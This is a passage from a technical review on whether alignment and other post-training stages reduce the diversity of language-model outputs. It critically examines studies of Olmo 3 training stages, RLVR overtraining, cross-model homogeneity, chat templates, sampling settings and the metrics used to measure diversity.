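Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, are less reassuring. They study training that maximises only the average reward, without a KL penalty. If two answers are equally good, every way of dividing the probability between them is then equally good too, so the result depends on the path that training takes. They assume a model with one adjustable number per answer, converted into probabilities in the usual way, and training in tiny, noise-free steps. If p_i is the current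 probability of answer i and a_i is its advantage, meaning its reward minus the current average reward, then

d/dt log(p_i / p_j) = p_i a_i − p_j a_j

Because p_i multiplies the advantage, an answer gains faster if the model already gives it more often. Suppose two good answers with reward 1 start at 50 and 30 per cent, and a bad one with reward 0 starts at 20 per cent. The average reward is 0.8, so both good answers have an advantage of 0.2. But the right-hand side of the equation is 0.10 − 0.06, which is positive, so the more common answer's lead grows. By the time the bad answer has fallen to 1 per cent, the good ones are at roughly 78 and 21 per cent.

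For equally good answers, the equation supports a weaker claim than the one Sinha and colleagues make, which is that collapse is inevitable and the lead grows exponentially. If there were no bad answer, both advantages would be zero and the answers' probabilities would not change. When there is a bad answer, the advantages shrink as it disappears, so the drift slows.

Adding a KL penalty also gives the objective a single optimum, where the two good answers return to their starting proportions. The penalty therefore does more than oppose the pressure to collapse, which is all that Sinha and colleagues say it does. With a weak penalty, a model might still drift a long way, and training may end before the penalty pulls it back. In one of their experiments, on a grid with four equally good regions, a standard algorithm put most of its probability on a single region despite a bonus for varied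 behaviour.

*Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, a forum post, attributes mode collapse to the rule for updating the model rather than to the objective. It describes a modified rule that gives each action only a finite amount of reinforcement. In the simple setting it analyses, this stops the model from settling entirely on the action with the highest reward. The update rule seems the more likely cause when answers are equally good, because the path of training matters most there.

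### From answers to views

In these arguments, y is a particular text. A view such as "children owe their parents daily care" can be worded in many ways, and its share of the model's answers is the sum of the probabilities of all those wordings. Under the formula for π*, this share is proportional to the view's starting share multiplied by the average of exp(reward/β) over its wordings. When β is small, the few wordings with the highest rewards dominate that average. The advice to move could therefore lose share to the other answer because the starting model rarely phrased it well, or because raters liked the other answer's headings. Raters may also favour typical-sounding text, whatever view it expresses.

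A model can concentrate on one answer and still present more than one view. If 80 per cent of raters prefer a reply that lays out both sides to one that takes a side, the optimal model at β = 0.1 gives the balanced reply nearly every time.

Each prompt also has its own optimum. If a prompt asks for the opinion of someone who believes in filial duty, raters will presumably prefer an answer that argues for duty, and the same mathematics concentrates the model on that answer. So the theory predicts default collapse for the plain question but gives no reason to expect worse in-context steerability, and even suggests that preference training could improve it. This prediction could fail if the preference data contain few such prompts, or if raters penalise the minority view even when the prompt asks for it.

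Amplification also explains only part of what Murthy and colleagues measured. It could explain why simulated people all choose the same green for jealousy. But in the similarity task, the simulated people disagreed often enough and still did not form groups with distinct concepts. A formula that treats each question separately cannot explain this lack of groups, unless the answers become so uniform that no disagreement is left.

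### From views to internal representations

Xiao and colleagues assume that the model can produce any set of probabilities and that training finds the best one. The other optimum calculations also need these assumptions in some form. They allow the probabilities to be optimised directly, without considering the model's weights, the adjustable numbers that produce its activations. Very different weights can give the same probabilities, so the solution does not determine what happens inside the model.

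A large change in behaviour may need only a small change in the computation. In the 60 to 40 example at β = 0.1, the share of one answer rises from 50 to 98 per cent. If the two answers differ in their first word, "Move" or "Stay", the model can do this by raising the score of one word relative to the other by about 4 just before it produces the word. Its earlier computation about duty, distance and ageing parents could stay the same.

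Extending the conclusion to internal representations requires assuming that a model keeps a distinction only while it affects the answers that training rewards, and that preference training stops the distinction between the two views from affecting those answers. The first assumption is doubtful. Training adjusts weights according to their effect on the objective, so if a feature has stopped affecting the answers, the objective creates no pressure to erase it. The feature could still fade if training also shrinks all weights slightly at every step, as is common, or if new learning overwrites it.

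The second half is even less plausible for a view as ordinary as filial duty. The model needs the distinction to summarise a novel about a dutiful son, or to understand a user who already lives with her mother and resents it. Even a model that always advises the daughter to stay has to recognise the advice to move to avoid giving it. The premise is more credible for a view that rarely comes up in other tasks, such as a minor sect's teaching on inheritance.

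## Is it value training that removes variety, or other parts of post-training?

Mathematically, RLHF should concentrate a model's answers no matter what the raters' preferences are about, and SFT can narrow the range of answers without using any preferences. Researchers therefore have to measure the same model after each stage of post-training to see which stages remove variety in practice.

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to separate the effects of different parts of post-training. It compared SFT, RLHF and best-of-n sampling, in which a model drafts several answers and the reward model picks one. In its experiments, RLHF generalised better than SFT to inputs unlike the training data, but made the outputs less varied. The paper is still a standard citation for the claim that RLHF reduces diversity,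 but comparing RLHF with SFT can't show how much variety SFT had already removed.

*Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (O'Mahony, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2024) measured how each stage affects variety in a model's next-word predictions and, separately, in its finished answers. SFT and reward-based training affected the two differently, so which stage is responsible for the loss of variety depends partly on which kind is measured.

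### Thirteen versions of one model

Olmo 3 allows a more detailed comparison because its developers released the model after every stage of training. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* covers 13 versions with about 7 billion parameters each: the base model and 12 others trained from it by three different routes.

The Think models first went through SFT on about 2.3 million answers, including the reasoning, from two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. They then had DPO on about 200,000 pairs of answers, followed by RLVR. The Instruct models started from the Think model after its SFT stage. They had a second round of SFT on 2.2 million examples without reasoning, from a wider range of sources including several GPT models, and then their own DPO and RLVR. The six RL-Zero models had only RLVR, with rewards for maths, code, instruction following or a general mixture.

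Karouzos and colleagues drew 16 answers to each prompt, on 15 tasks ranging from news summaries to short stories. Their main measure, semantic diversity, uses a separate model to turn each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and averages the distances between these embeddings. It is 0 if all 16 answers mean the same thing and close to 1 if they have nothing in common. A second measure, the Vendi score, converts the same distances into an effective number of different answers, so it isn't an independent check on the first. Of the other two measures, one counts distinct word sequences and the other estimates how often answers contradict one another.

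The table gives the average change in semantic diversity at each stage, in percentage points of the base model's diversity.

| Lineage | SFT | DPO | RLVR | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | no such stage | no such stage | −7 | 93% |

Nearly all of the Think models' loss of variety happened during SFT, before any preference training. DPO had a much larger effect in the Instruct lineage, so its effect depended heavily on the starting model. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that DPO had little left to remove from Think because both the preferred and the rejected answers already resembled what the model would normally produce.

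The Instruct models finished with slightly less variety than the Think models, so these results don't show that broad SFT data protect it. Karouzos and colleagues accept this, and say that the composition of the data affects when and how sharply diversity falls, but not how far. Even that is hard to establish here, because Instruct's SFT began with a model that had already lost 62 per cent. The −38 in the table is therefore a partial recovery, and nobody knows what the same data would have done to the base model. The two lineages also differ in their teachers, answer format and DPO pairs, and the researchers had no models whose training differed in only one of these.

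The 93 per cent for RL-Zero is less impressive than it looks, because a model whose behaviour hardly changes in training will also keep most of its variety. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the base model got 56 per cent right at the first attempt, the RL-Zero models got between 50 and 61 per cent, and the final Think model got 93 per cent. The result still rules out the idea that any reinforcement learning quickly destroys diversity, since the RL-Zero models stayed varied even without a KL penalty to hold them near the base model.

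On story prompts, the wording became more varied even as the stories became more alike in meaning. The score for distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the final Think model, while semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Counting repeated phrases would not have revealed this loss of semantic diversity.

### Why two teachers could be enough

SFT trains a model to give high probability to the example answers, so a perfectly trained model reproduces their distribution. Suppose the base model tells the woman with ageing parents to move back 60 per cent of the time and to stay 40 per cent. Two of its answers drawn at random disagree 48 per cent of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). Suppose also that two teachers each supply half the examples, and that one advises staying 90 per cent of the time and the other 80 per cent. The trained model then advises staying 85 per cent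 of the time, and two of its answers disagree about 26 per cent of the time.

In this example, nobody has expressed a preference and no reward model has scored anything. The developers might have chosen both teachers for their skill at mathematics. The same thing happens with choices unrelated to values, such as how to open a story or which method to use on a geometry problem.

Adding teachers increases variety only if the teachers differ from one another. Ten teachers that each advise staying 85 per cent of the time would produce the same student as these two. This may be one reason Instruct did not end up with more variety despite its wider range of sources, although the study does not test this directly.

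The 62 per cent loss at SFT shows that a model can collapse before its own preference training, but some of the cause may lie in its teachers' preference training. The teachers have been through post-training themselves, and if alignment made their advice more uniform, a student could inherit that uniformity from examples that look like plain reasoning practice.

### Contested questions and ordinary ones

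Two tasks bear more directly on values. PRISM has prompts on contested topics, and TruthfulQA has questions that invite common misconceptions. The final Think model lost 78 per cent of the base model's semantic diversity on PRISM and 79 per cent on TruthfulQA. Karouzos and colleagues call these the steepest losses for Think, and say that two teachers can't represent the range of perspectives such questions require.

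Their own task-by-task results don't support a special effect on values. The share of diversity left at the end of training was as follows.

| Task | Think | Instruct | RL-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSum (news summaries) | 20% | 18% | 94% |
| TruthfulQA | 21% | 33% | 99% |
| PRISM | 22% | 22% | 95% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 30% | 45% | 95% |
| WritingPrompts (stories) | 37% | 37% | 100% |
| WildBench (requests from real users) | 52% | 35% | 89% |

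Summaries of news articles lost slightly more diversity than answers to contested questions did. WildBench, which the study also classes as a test of value pluralism, was among the tasks where Think lost the least. Despite its broader data, Instruct had exactly as little diversity on PRISM as Think, so it is doubtful that the two teachers explain that loss.

The measure of contradiction moved much less. For PRISM it fell from 1.09 in the base model to 1.04 in Think and 0.95 in Instruct, where 1 is neutral and higher scores mean that answers contradict each other. Perhaps the Think model's answers still take different sides, in prose that has become very similar. Karouzos and colleagues say they can't tell whether the contradictions reflect several coherent stances or plain inconsistency. The classifier was also built for single sentences, so they compared each sentence of one answer with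 the sentence in the same position in another. These pairs will often be about different things, which pushes the score towards 1 whether or not the answers contradict each other.

TruthfulQA is the closest thing in the study to a test of honesty training. The base model's first answer was correct 10.0 per cent of the time, Think's 8.6 and Instruct's 8.1. By this scoring, the models' answers became far more alike without becoming more truthful, so replacing falsehoods with truths doesn't explain the loss of variety here. Taking the most common of 16 answers lowered accuracy further for every model, because that answer was so often the misconception.

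### Does the reasoning step cause it?

Think models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this format might itself make their answers less varied. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues inserted an empty reasoning section so the models had to answer immediately. They measured only the final answers in both conditions.

Removing the reasoning made almost no difference to diversity on the questions about values. Semantic diversity rose from 0.091 to 0.102 on PRISM, where the base model scored 0.408, and from 0.075 to 0.089 on TruthfulQA, where the base model scored 0.353. Removing the reasoning also lowered accuracy, including by 32 percentage points on HumanEval, a programming test. The researchers conclude that training had built the collapse in diversity into the model's weights.

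They also report that diversity didn't recover on any task, but the results in their appendix contradict this. On TL;DR, a set of Reddit posts to summarise, diversity rose from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. On one of the two news sets, it rose from 0.091 to 0.220, compared with the base model's 0.279. The summaries got much worse at the same time. On TL;DR, an AI judge preferred them to the reference summaries 12.5 per cent of the time, down from 38.2 per cent. The recovered diversity may therefore come mostly from bad summaries.

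For contested questions, the conclusion holds, but it covers only the answers a model gives by default when it skips its reasoning, not its ability to argue another view on request.

### Lost errors and lost alternatives

A model that stops making mistakes will give less varied answers, and that loss of variety is not a problem. On six tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity among all 16 answers and among only the correct ones. For example, if diversity falls by 0.20 among all answers and by 0.05 among correct ones, they attribute a quarter of the loss to genuine narrowing and the rest to the removal of errors.

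By their account, genuine narrowing makes up 83.4 per cent of the drop on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions about form. The figure is 57 to 64 per cent for mathematics, 38 per cent for MBPP (a set of short programming problems) and under 10 per cent for HumanEval.

The table in the paper's appendix gives different shares for the final models. On MBPP, Think's diversity fell from 0.291 to 0.089 among all answers and from 0.196 to 0.064 among correct ones. Genuine narrowing therefore accounts for 65 per cent of Think's loss, and the same calculation gives 62 per cent for Instruct. The other 38 per cent of Instruct's loss comes from removed errors, so the paper may have swapped the two shares, or averaged over other versions of the model. On IFEval, the table implies that genuine narrowing accounts for 95 per cent of the loss for Think and 91 per cent for Instruct. The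 tasks still rank in the same order, but the exact percentages deserve little weight.

The split has its own weakness, because diversity among correct answers can be measured only on questions where a model gets at least two of its 16 answers right. The base model fails many questions that Think answers easily, so the two models' averages cover different questions. On IFEval, an answer counts as correct if it satisfies the formal instruction, so an incoherent reply of the right length passes. When a model stops writing such replies, the method counts the change as a loss of diversity.

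This split isn't possible for the daughter's question or for PRISM, because neither has a list of correct answers. An AI judge preferred the final Think model's answers on PRISM to the base model's 94 per cent of the time, so some of the lost variety was presumably poor writing or wandering off the subject. The method can't show how much of the lost variety consisted of views that somebody holds. Karouzos and colleagues say they can detect that a distribution has narrowed but not which perspectives have gone.

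The study covers one family of small models at one temperature, 0.6. The base model's recommended temperature is 1.0, and lowering it to 0.6 reduced semantic diversity by 11 per cent, far less than the losses from training. Results could differ for larger models or other developers' data.

### A loss with no values in the reward

RLVR is the clearest case of lost variety without value training, since the reward depends only on whether an answer is correct. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a fixed set of mathematics problems for 20 epochs, or complete passes through the set, and then tested it on two harder sets.

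Between the fifth and twentieth epochs of training, the share of problems the model solved at the first attempt barely changed, from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent. The share it solved at least once in 256 attempts fell from 75.2 to 70.6 per cent, so it no longer solved some problems that it used to solve occasionally.

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is

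Pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

During training, the model tried each problem eight times. One success in eight suggests a success rate of 1/8, and at that rate at least one of 256 attempts is practically certain to succeed. Further training on such a problem can't add to Pass@256, but it still strengthens whichever correct solutions the model already favours. Chen and colleagues call this overtraining. By the end, the model solved 64 per cent of the training problems at least seven times out of eight, up from 16 per cent.

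The paper's claim that any problem with one observed success is effectively solved is too strong. A model with a 0.005 chance of solving a problem on each attempt has about a 4 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts, and even when it does, its Pass@256 on that problem is only 72 per cent. But the experiment supports the paper's general account. Training only on problems that the model had failed eight times out of eight raised Pass@256 on difficult tests above the base model's. Ordinary training also made some previously unsolvable problems solvable, but it made a larger number of solvable problems unsolvable.

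Pass@256 doesn't directly measure variety, since a model could keep solving a problem by one method after forgetting five others. But the result is still strong evidence that narrowing doesn't require value training, because this model narrowed without being rewarded for being kind, honest or inoffensive. RL-Zero's 93 per cent shows that RLVR doesn't always narrow models to the same extent. Twenty passes over one set of problems is a lot of training, which probably explains some of the difference.

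### Different developers, similar answers

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) found a good deal of similarity between models from different companies. If each company's values had caused the narrowing, its models might have narrowed in a different direction from other companies' models. The researchers put 100 open-ended questions from real chatbot conversations to more than 70 models and analysed 25 in detail. Each model answered every question 50 times.

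The average similarity between two different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, where 1 means identical embeddings. DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.81. When asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, both used the phrases "sleek, without compromising" and "with bold, eye-catching".

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) objects that these numbers have no proper baseline. Two answers to the same question share a topic and a format, so their embeddings will be similar even if their ideas aren't. The paper found that 20 to 32 per cent of same-question pairs with different ideas score above 0.8 for similarity, the level that *Artificial Hivemind* uses as its main sign of repetition. Pairs in the original data exceed that level two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains.

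Their own data show convergence that doesn't depend on embeddings. Of 750 metaphors about time from 15 Google, Anthropic and OpenAI models, 80.5 per cent compared it to a river. Neither group collected answers from people, who might also compare time to a river, since the comparison is an old one.

Jiang and colleagues do not settle the cause. They mention pretraining data, alignment, memorisation and contamination from synthetic text as possible causes, but they did not follow models through the stages of training. The pattern would fit well with models learning from the same teacher models, or from the same internet text. Neither explanation requires the companies to have similar values. Similar alignment remains possible, though, because most of the companies train for helpfulness and harmlessness in some form.

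One part of Jiang and colleagues' work does point towards preference training. They had 25 people rate each of several hundred answers, and compared the ratings with the scores of reward models. The scores matched the ratings less closely for answers that people rated about equally, and for answers on which people disagreed. If a reward model gives different scores to two answers that people like equally well, RLHF amplifies the false difference as it would a real preference. However, correlations usually fall when the items compared are nearly equal, because there is less variation to predict. The weaker match therefore doesn't prove that reward models are less accurate on such answers.

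### How much belongs to helpfulness, honesty or harmlessness?

No published figure separates the effect of value training on variety from the effects of other parts of post-training. Comparing the Olmo stages can't provide one, because values are trained at more than one stage. DPO pairs mix values with matters of taste, and an SFT example about geometry may carry a teacher's habits of tone. Attributing all the variety lost during DPO to value alignment would include losses caused by training on taste and miss any caused by value training at other stages.

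Of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, helpfulness is the hardest to separate from the rest of post-training, because nearly all post-training aims at it in some sense. For example, a summary that sticks to the article is more helpful than one that drifts into another subject, and it is also more like other good summaries. The Olmo results provide little support for honesty as a cause, since TruthfulQA accuracy did not rise. They also provide little evidence about harmlessness, because none of the 15 tasks was built to measure refusals or caution.

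The comparison between tasks gives some reason to doubt that value training is the main cause of the lost variety. If it were, answers to contested questions should have lost much more variety than news summaries, and they didn't. But the comparison wouldn't reveal an effect that was similar across tasks. Training a model to be careful and agreeable could make it more uniform about everything, including which colour it associates with the word "obligation".

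To isolate the effect of values, researchers would need to train copies of one base model on the same prompts, from the same teachers, in the same format, and change only the values in the answers. None of the studies here does this, and apparently no published study does it for ordinary helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness data. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer came closest by training models towards one side of a cultural disagreement. They showed that value content can produce a one-sided default if all of it favors the same side. An ordinary assistant's training mixes such content with millions of examples about code, arithmetic and formatting, and no one knows yet what share of its lost variety comes from the values.

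## How much of the measured loss comes from the measure?

Every measurement of lost diversity depends on which answers the researchers counted, how they sampled them and how they compared them. These choices can make a loss look larger than it is, and some can hide one.

### Variety made of errors

A base model asked whether the daughter should move back might give sensible advice, a list of other people's questions or half a web page. The useless answers rarely resemble one another, so they raise most diversity scores. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, argue for counting only the variety among answers of adequate quality, which they call effective semantic diversity.

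A made-up example shows how much this can matter. Suppose each model answers the question 20 times. The base model gives 14 useless answers, all different, and 6 usable ones, which contain 5 different pieces of advice. The aligned model gives 20 usable answers, which contain 8 different pieces of advice, but one appears 10 times and another 4 times.

| Invented example | Base model | Aligned model |
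|---|---|---|
| Usable answers out of 20 | 6 | 20 |
| Different answers of any quality | 19 | 8 |
| Different usable answers | 5 | 8 |
| Chance that two usable answers differ | 93% | 73% |

Alignment removed more than half of the variety across all answers but added some among the usable ones. A user who reads all 20 answers finds eight different pieces of advice instead of five, although two usable answers are more likely to be the same than before alignment.

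Shypula and colleagues found much the same pattern in real models. They wrote 108 open-ended programming tasks that specify an input but not what to do with it, and had each model write 32 programs per task. They tested Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 base models and their post-trained versions, with up to 70 billion parameters. A program was valid if it ran on every test input without an error and returned something, and two programs had the same meaning if they returned the same outputs. Preference-tuned models were much less diverse than base models on an embedding-based measure, but more diverse on effective semantic diversity, which counts only valid programs that differ in meaning. The same reversal appeared on 100 creative-writing prompts, where GPT-4.1 mini scored both quality and similarity.

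Preference-tuned models also had more effective diversity than SFT models, although the difference was not statistically significant for DPO on the programming tasks. The preference-tuned models' valid programs were more repetitive, but these models scored higher on effective diversity because many more of their programs ran.

As printed, the formula for programs counts a pair as different whenever one program works and the other fails. A model that writes the same working program half the time and broken ones the other half would score about 0.5, while a model that always writes that working program would score 0. Failures can therefore raise the score, most of all when about half of a model's programs work, and this could favour either side of a comparison. The formula for creative writing avoids the problem by multiplying the two quality scores together.

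A quality filter can also hide a loss. We can check whether a program runs, but someone has to judge which answers to the daughter are adequate. If the judge is an aligned model that treats strict filial duty as unhealthy, it will mark down answers that argue for it. If those answers disappear after alignment, quality will appear to have improved.

The repetition among valid programs is the best evidence that the loss doesn't consist entirely of errors. In the Olmo 3 results, too, more than half of the loss on mathematics problems remained when only correct answers counted. The correction overturns the common claim that aligned models offer fewer usable alternatives to someone who draws 20 or 30 answers, but not the claim that their usable answers are more repetitive.

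### Five views in one answer

Variety that was spread across several answers can also end up within a single, longer answer. In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) compared the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Llama 2 Chat on 434 controversial yes-or-no questions, such as whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's ark, and on 50 open-ended questions, many of them requests for advice. Each model answered every question five times.

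On the controversial questions, the average vocabulary overlap between two answers from the same model rose from 0.17 in the base model to 0.36 in the chat model, on a scale from 0 to 1. The chat model's answers were also eleven times as long. GPT-4 sorted the answers into "yes", "no", "both" and "other". Most of the base model's answers took one side, while the chat model gave "both" far more often and was more consistent from one answer to the next. In Sorensen and colleagues' terms, the chat model was less distributionally pluralistic and more Overton-pluralistic than the base model.

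Lake and colleagues then checked whether the chat model had dropped useful content. GPT-4 rated how fully a chat answer covered the information in a base answer, and how helpful the base answer was. They found that the base answers with information missing from the chat answer were mostly unhelpful, and concluded that alignment suppresses little useful information.

This test is fairly easy to pass. A chat answer of several hundred words can contain everything in a base answer of a few dozen, and a sentence such as "some people feel that children owe their parents care" might count as covering a full argument for that view. GPT-4 had also been aligned, so its standard of helpfulness may be similar to the chat model's.

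One answer that lists five views can be more or less diverse than five answers with one view each, depending on who reads them. The daughter will probably read only one answer, so the list tells her about five views instead of one. For a million users, it matters whether the list changes. Five copies of the same list contain as many views as the five separate answers, but if the base model would have produced a sixth view on its tenth attempt, a fixed list omits it. A fixed list also gives every user the same views in the same order, with the same emphasis. A list is useless for simulating a survey, because a real respondent picks one answer.

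Some losses cannot come from this shift, because the task leaves no room for a list. In Murthy and colleagues' colour experiment, each answer was a single colour code, although their score has other problems. The 750 metaphors about time that Schaeffer and colleagues collected are better evidence. In 132 of the answers, the model offered a menu of several metaphors. With the menus included, the effective number of comparisons was 6.23, which is about the spread of six equally common comparisons. Among the 617 answers that gave one metaphor, the effective number was only 1.86, and 85 per cent of them compared time to a river. Of the 37 different comparisons, 26 appeared only in menus.

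A shift towards longer answers can explain much of the apparent loss of diversity on controversial questions, where a balanced survey is often a good reply, but it can't explain why models so often make the same choice when they have to choose. For the metaphors, counting every one a model lists would even hide this repetition.

Lake and colleagues also tested whether a base model can imitate an aligned one without further training. They gave the base model example answers from the chat model and a summary of the target answer. On the open-ended questions, the best of five attempts had a vocabulary overlap of 0.33 with the chat model's answer, nearly the same as the 0.34 between two chat answers. They take this as evidence that alignment selects behaviour the base model already had. However, the summary contained much of the target answer's content, and comparing the best of five attempts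 with an average favours the base model. Showing a loss would also require the opposite test, in which the chat model tries to reproduce the base model's variety.

### Chat templates

Chat software wraps every message in a template, a set of markers that show where the user's turn begins and where the model's reply should start. Developers use the same markers during SFT. Base models haven't been trained to use them, so researchers usually give base models plain text. When researchers compare a base model with a chat model, both the weights and the prompt format may therefore differ.

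Yun, An and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Format*, kept the weights fixed and changed only the format. They gave five post-trained models nine tasks, including explanations, short stories and book recommendations, once with the full template and once as a bare instruction. Diversity was higher without the template in 41 of the 45 comparisons. On one set of short stories, removing the template doubled Llama 3 8B Instruct's diversity score from 0.19 to 0.38. They also asked for a random news item 1,024 times. With the template, nearly all the headlines were about science, while the bare instruction also produced headlines about sport, health and politics.

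The choice of markers seems to matter less than the presence of a dialogue. Replacing the markers with meaningless ones, or with the plain words "user" and "assistant", restored only some of the variety. With the template, the models' next-word predictions were also more certain from early in the answer. Yun and colleagues suggest that the template triggers behavior learned in fine-tuning.

Some of the variety that returns without a template may consist of errors, because a model trained with a template does worse without it. To separate the two effects, Yun and colleagues trained one copy of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with the template and another on the same data without it.

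| Format | Accuracy on GSM8K | Diversity of explanations | Diversity of short stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template in training and testing | 39% | 0.462 | 0.365 |
| Template in training only | 24% | 0.524 | 0.474 |
| No template in either | 44% | 0.585 | 0.398 |

The model trained and tested without a template gave more varied explanations and was more accurate on the mathematics test, so the extra variety was not just the result of a mismatch between training and testing. For short stories, its gain in variety was only about 30 per cent of the gain from dropping the template only at test time, which suggests that much of the latter gain came from the mismatch.

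If the same weights produce more varied text without the chat template's markers, the markers were suppressing variety that training had not removed. This supports default collapse and weakens the case for a deeper loss. Someone could still fairly call the loss real, because almost everyone who uses a chatbot uses it through a template and so gets the narrow answers. It is still unclear how much of the gap between base and chat models comes from templates, because all five models in the main comparison had been through post-training.

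### Why equal temperature isn't equal treatment

Researchers often sample from a base model and a tuned model at the same temperature and assume the comparison is fair. Sampling at temperature T raises the odds between two next words to the power 1/T. Suppose the base model begins its advice with "Move" 60 per cent of the time and "Stay" 40 per cent, and the tuned model does so 98 and 2 per cent of the time. At a temperature of 1, two answers from the base model disagree 48 per cent of the time and two from the tuned model 3.9 per cent. At 0.6, the temperature Karouzos, Tan and Aletras used for Olmo 3, these figures fall to 45 and 0.3 per cent.

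The tuned model therefore appears to keep 8 per cent of the base model's disagreement at one temperature and less than 1 per cent at the other, although neither model has changed. Lake and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which squares the odds, so their chat model may look more consistent than it would at 1.

Top-p sampling, another common setting, has a similar effect. At 0.9, the model samples only from the smallest set of words that together have at least 90 per cent of the probability. In the example, "Move" has more than 90 per cent by itself in the tuned model, so "Stay" never appears, however many answers the researcher draws. The base model can still produce both. Yun and colleagues and *Artificial Hivemind* both used this setting, so their samples would leave out a minority answer of this kind even when the model still gave it some probability.

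Raising the temperature for the tuned model alone is a poor solution. The tuned model would need a temperature of nearly 10 to match the base model in this example, and because temperature applies to every word, the rest of the answer would be gibberish. Yun and colleagues found that higher temperatures added variety, but less with the template than without it. So sampling settings can greatly exaggerate a loss, but the underlying concentration is real, because undoing it by raising the temperature also makes the text worse.

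### Words, topics and claims

Even with the same answers in front of them, researchers can reach different conclusions by comparing them in different ways. Lexical measures compare wording. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) includes one that breaks each answer into overlapping strings of four characters and computes

similarity = |G₁ ∩ G₂| / |G₁ ∪ G₂|

where G₁ and G₂ are the sets of strings in the two answers. The result is the number of strings they share, divided by the number that occur in either. This doesn't depend on another model's judgement, but it ignores meaning. The same calculation with whole words shows the problem. "Your parents need you, so move back" and "Your parents don't need you, so don't move back" share seven of their eight different words and give opposite advice. "Go home to them" agrees with the first sentence without sharing a word with it.

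Embedding-based measures are supposed to capture meaning but also respond to a shared topic, as Schaeffer and colleagues point out. In their data, two answers to the same prompt typically had a similarity score of 0.70 to 0.72 even if they expressed different ideas, while answers to unrelated prompts scored about 0.11. A score of 0.75 is therefore far above the score for unrelated texts but only slightly above the score for answers that express different ideas in response to the same prompt.

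Inference-based measures use a classifier to determine whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In principle they suit disagreements about values best, since they can distinguish "move" from "don't move", but they are hard to apply to long answers, as in the Olmo 3 study.

*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) checked 25 measures against human judgement. Eight people rated 90 pairs of answers for similarity in meaning and, separately, in form, such as length, layout and style. Embeddings of whole answers correlated at 0.42 with the ratings of meaning and only 0.14 with the ratings of form. Matching the answers sentence by sentence, with the same embedding model, raised the correlation for meaning to 0.61. Even a simple count of shared word sequences reached 0.54. The raters agreed only moderately with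 one another about meaning, which limited how high any measure's correlation could be.

One of their examples is a pair of answers that explain what a linear graph is (a chain of points joined by lines). The embedding similarity was 0.85. But one answer gives the end points one neighbour each, while the other gives every point two neighbours, which would make a closed loop. The raters gave the pair 3 out of 5 for meaning and 1 out of 5 for form.

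Qiu and colleagues then compared 18 recent models on 279 open-ended prompts. For each measure they calculated

N = (D_random − D_inter) / (D_random − D_intra)

where D_intra is the average distance between two answers from one model, D_inter the distance between answers from different models, and D_random the distance between answers picked at random from all prompts. N is 1 if different models are as close to each other as each is to itself, and 0 if they are as far apart as random answers.

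| Measure | N |
|---|---|
| Embeddings of whole answers | 0.91 |
| Sentence-by-sentence matching | 0.81 |
| Response length | 0.43 |
| Shared word sequences (BLEU) | 0.34 |
| Use of headings | 0.24 |
| Stock closing phrases | 0.10 |

Qiu and colleagues summarise their results as models saying similar things in different words. The difference in wording is well supported, but the 0.91 for embeddings is weaker evidence of similar meaning than it appears. Random pairs of answers mostly respond to different prompts, so they are very far apart, which pushes N towards 1. In the raw distances, answers from two different models are 74 per cent further apart than answers from the same model (0.176 against 0.101). Qiu and colleagues treat N only as a way to rank the measures.

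The choice of measure also affects whether models appear to be growing more alike. Qiu and colleagues took one model a year from each of five families between 2024 and 2026. The distance between different models fell by 10 per cent when measured by whole-answer embeddings but rose by 9.6 per cent when measured by sentence matching. Models moved apart on 14 of the 21 measures that changed significantly. Repetition within a single model rose more consistently, increasing on 17 of the 22 measures that changed. Model sizes and designs also changed over this period, so these trends don't isolate the effect of alignment.

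Their comparison of training stages bears more directly on alignment, and here the measures of content agree. The embedding distance between Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 fell from 0.252 after SFT to 0.172 after DPO and 0.164 after RLVR. The two models also became more similar by sentence matching and by both counts of shared wording, so the convergence doesn't depend on using embeddings. But both models come from the Allen Institute for AI, which may have trained them on related data, and no other models were compared across these stages. Qiu and colleagues also had to give the base models three example answers to get usable text, so they use the base models as a reference point and don't compare them directly with the later stages.

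Overall, the finding that individual models become more repetitive holds up across different measures better than the claim that all models are converging. The format of answers can become more distinctive while their content becomes less varied. In that case, a study that used only lexical measures might miss the loss of diversity, as it would have for the Olmo 3 stories.

### From varied text to varied representations

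A study would avoid all of these problems if it discarded useless answers, counted the views within each answer, matched the formats and sampling settings, and used a measure that agreed perfectly with human readers. It would then establish how varied the model's answers are under those conditions, but not how many perspectives the model represents internally.

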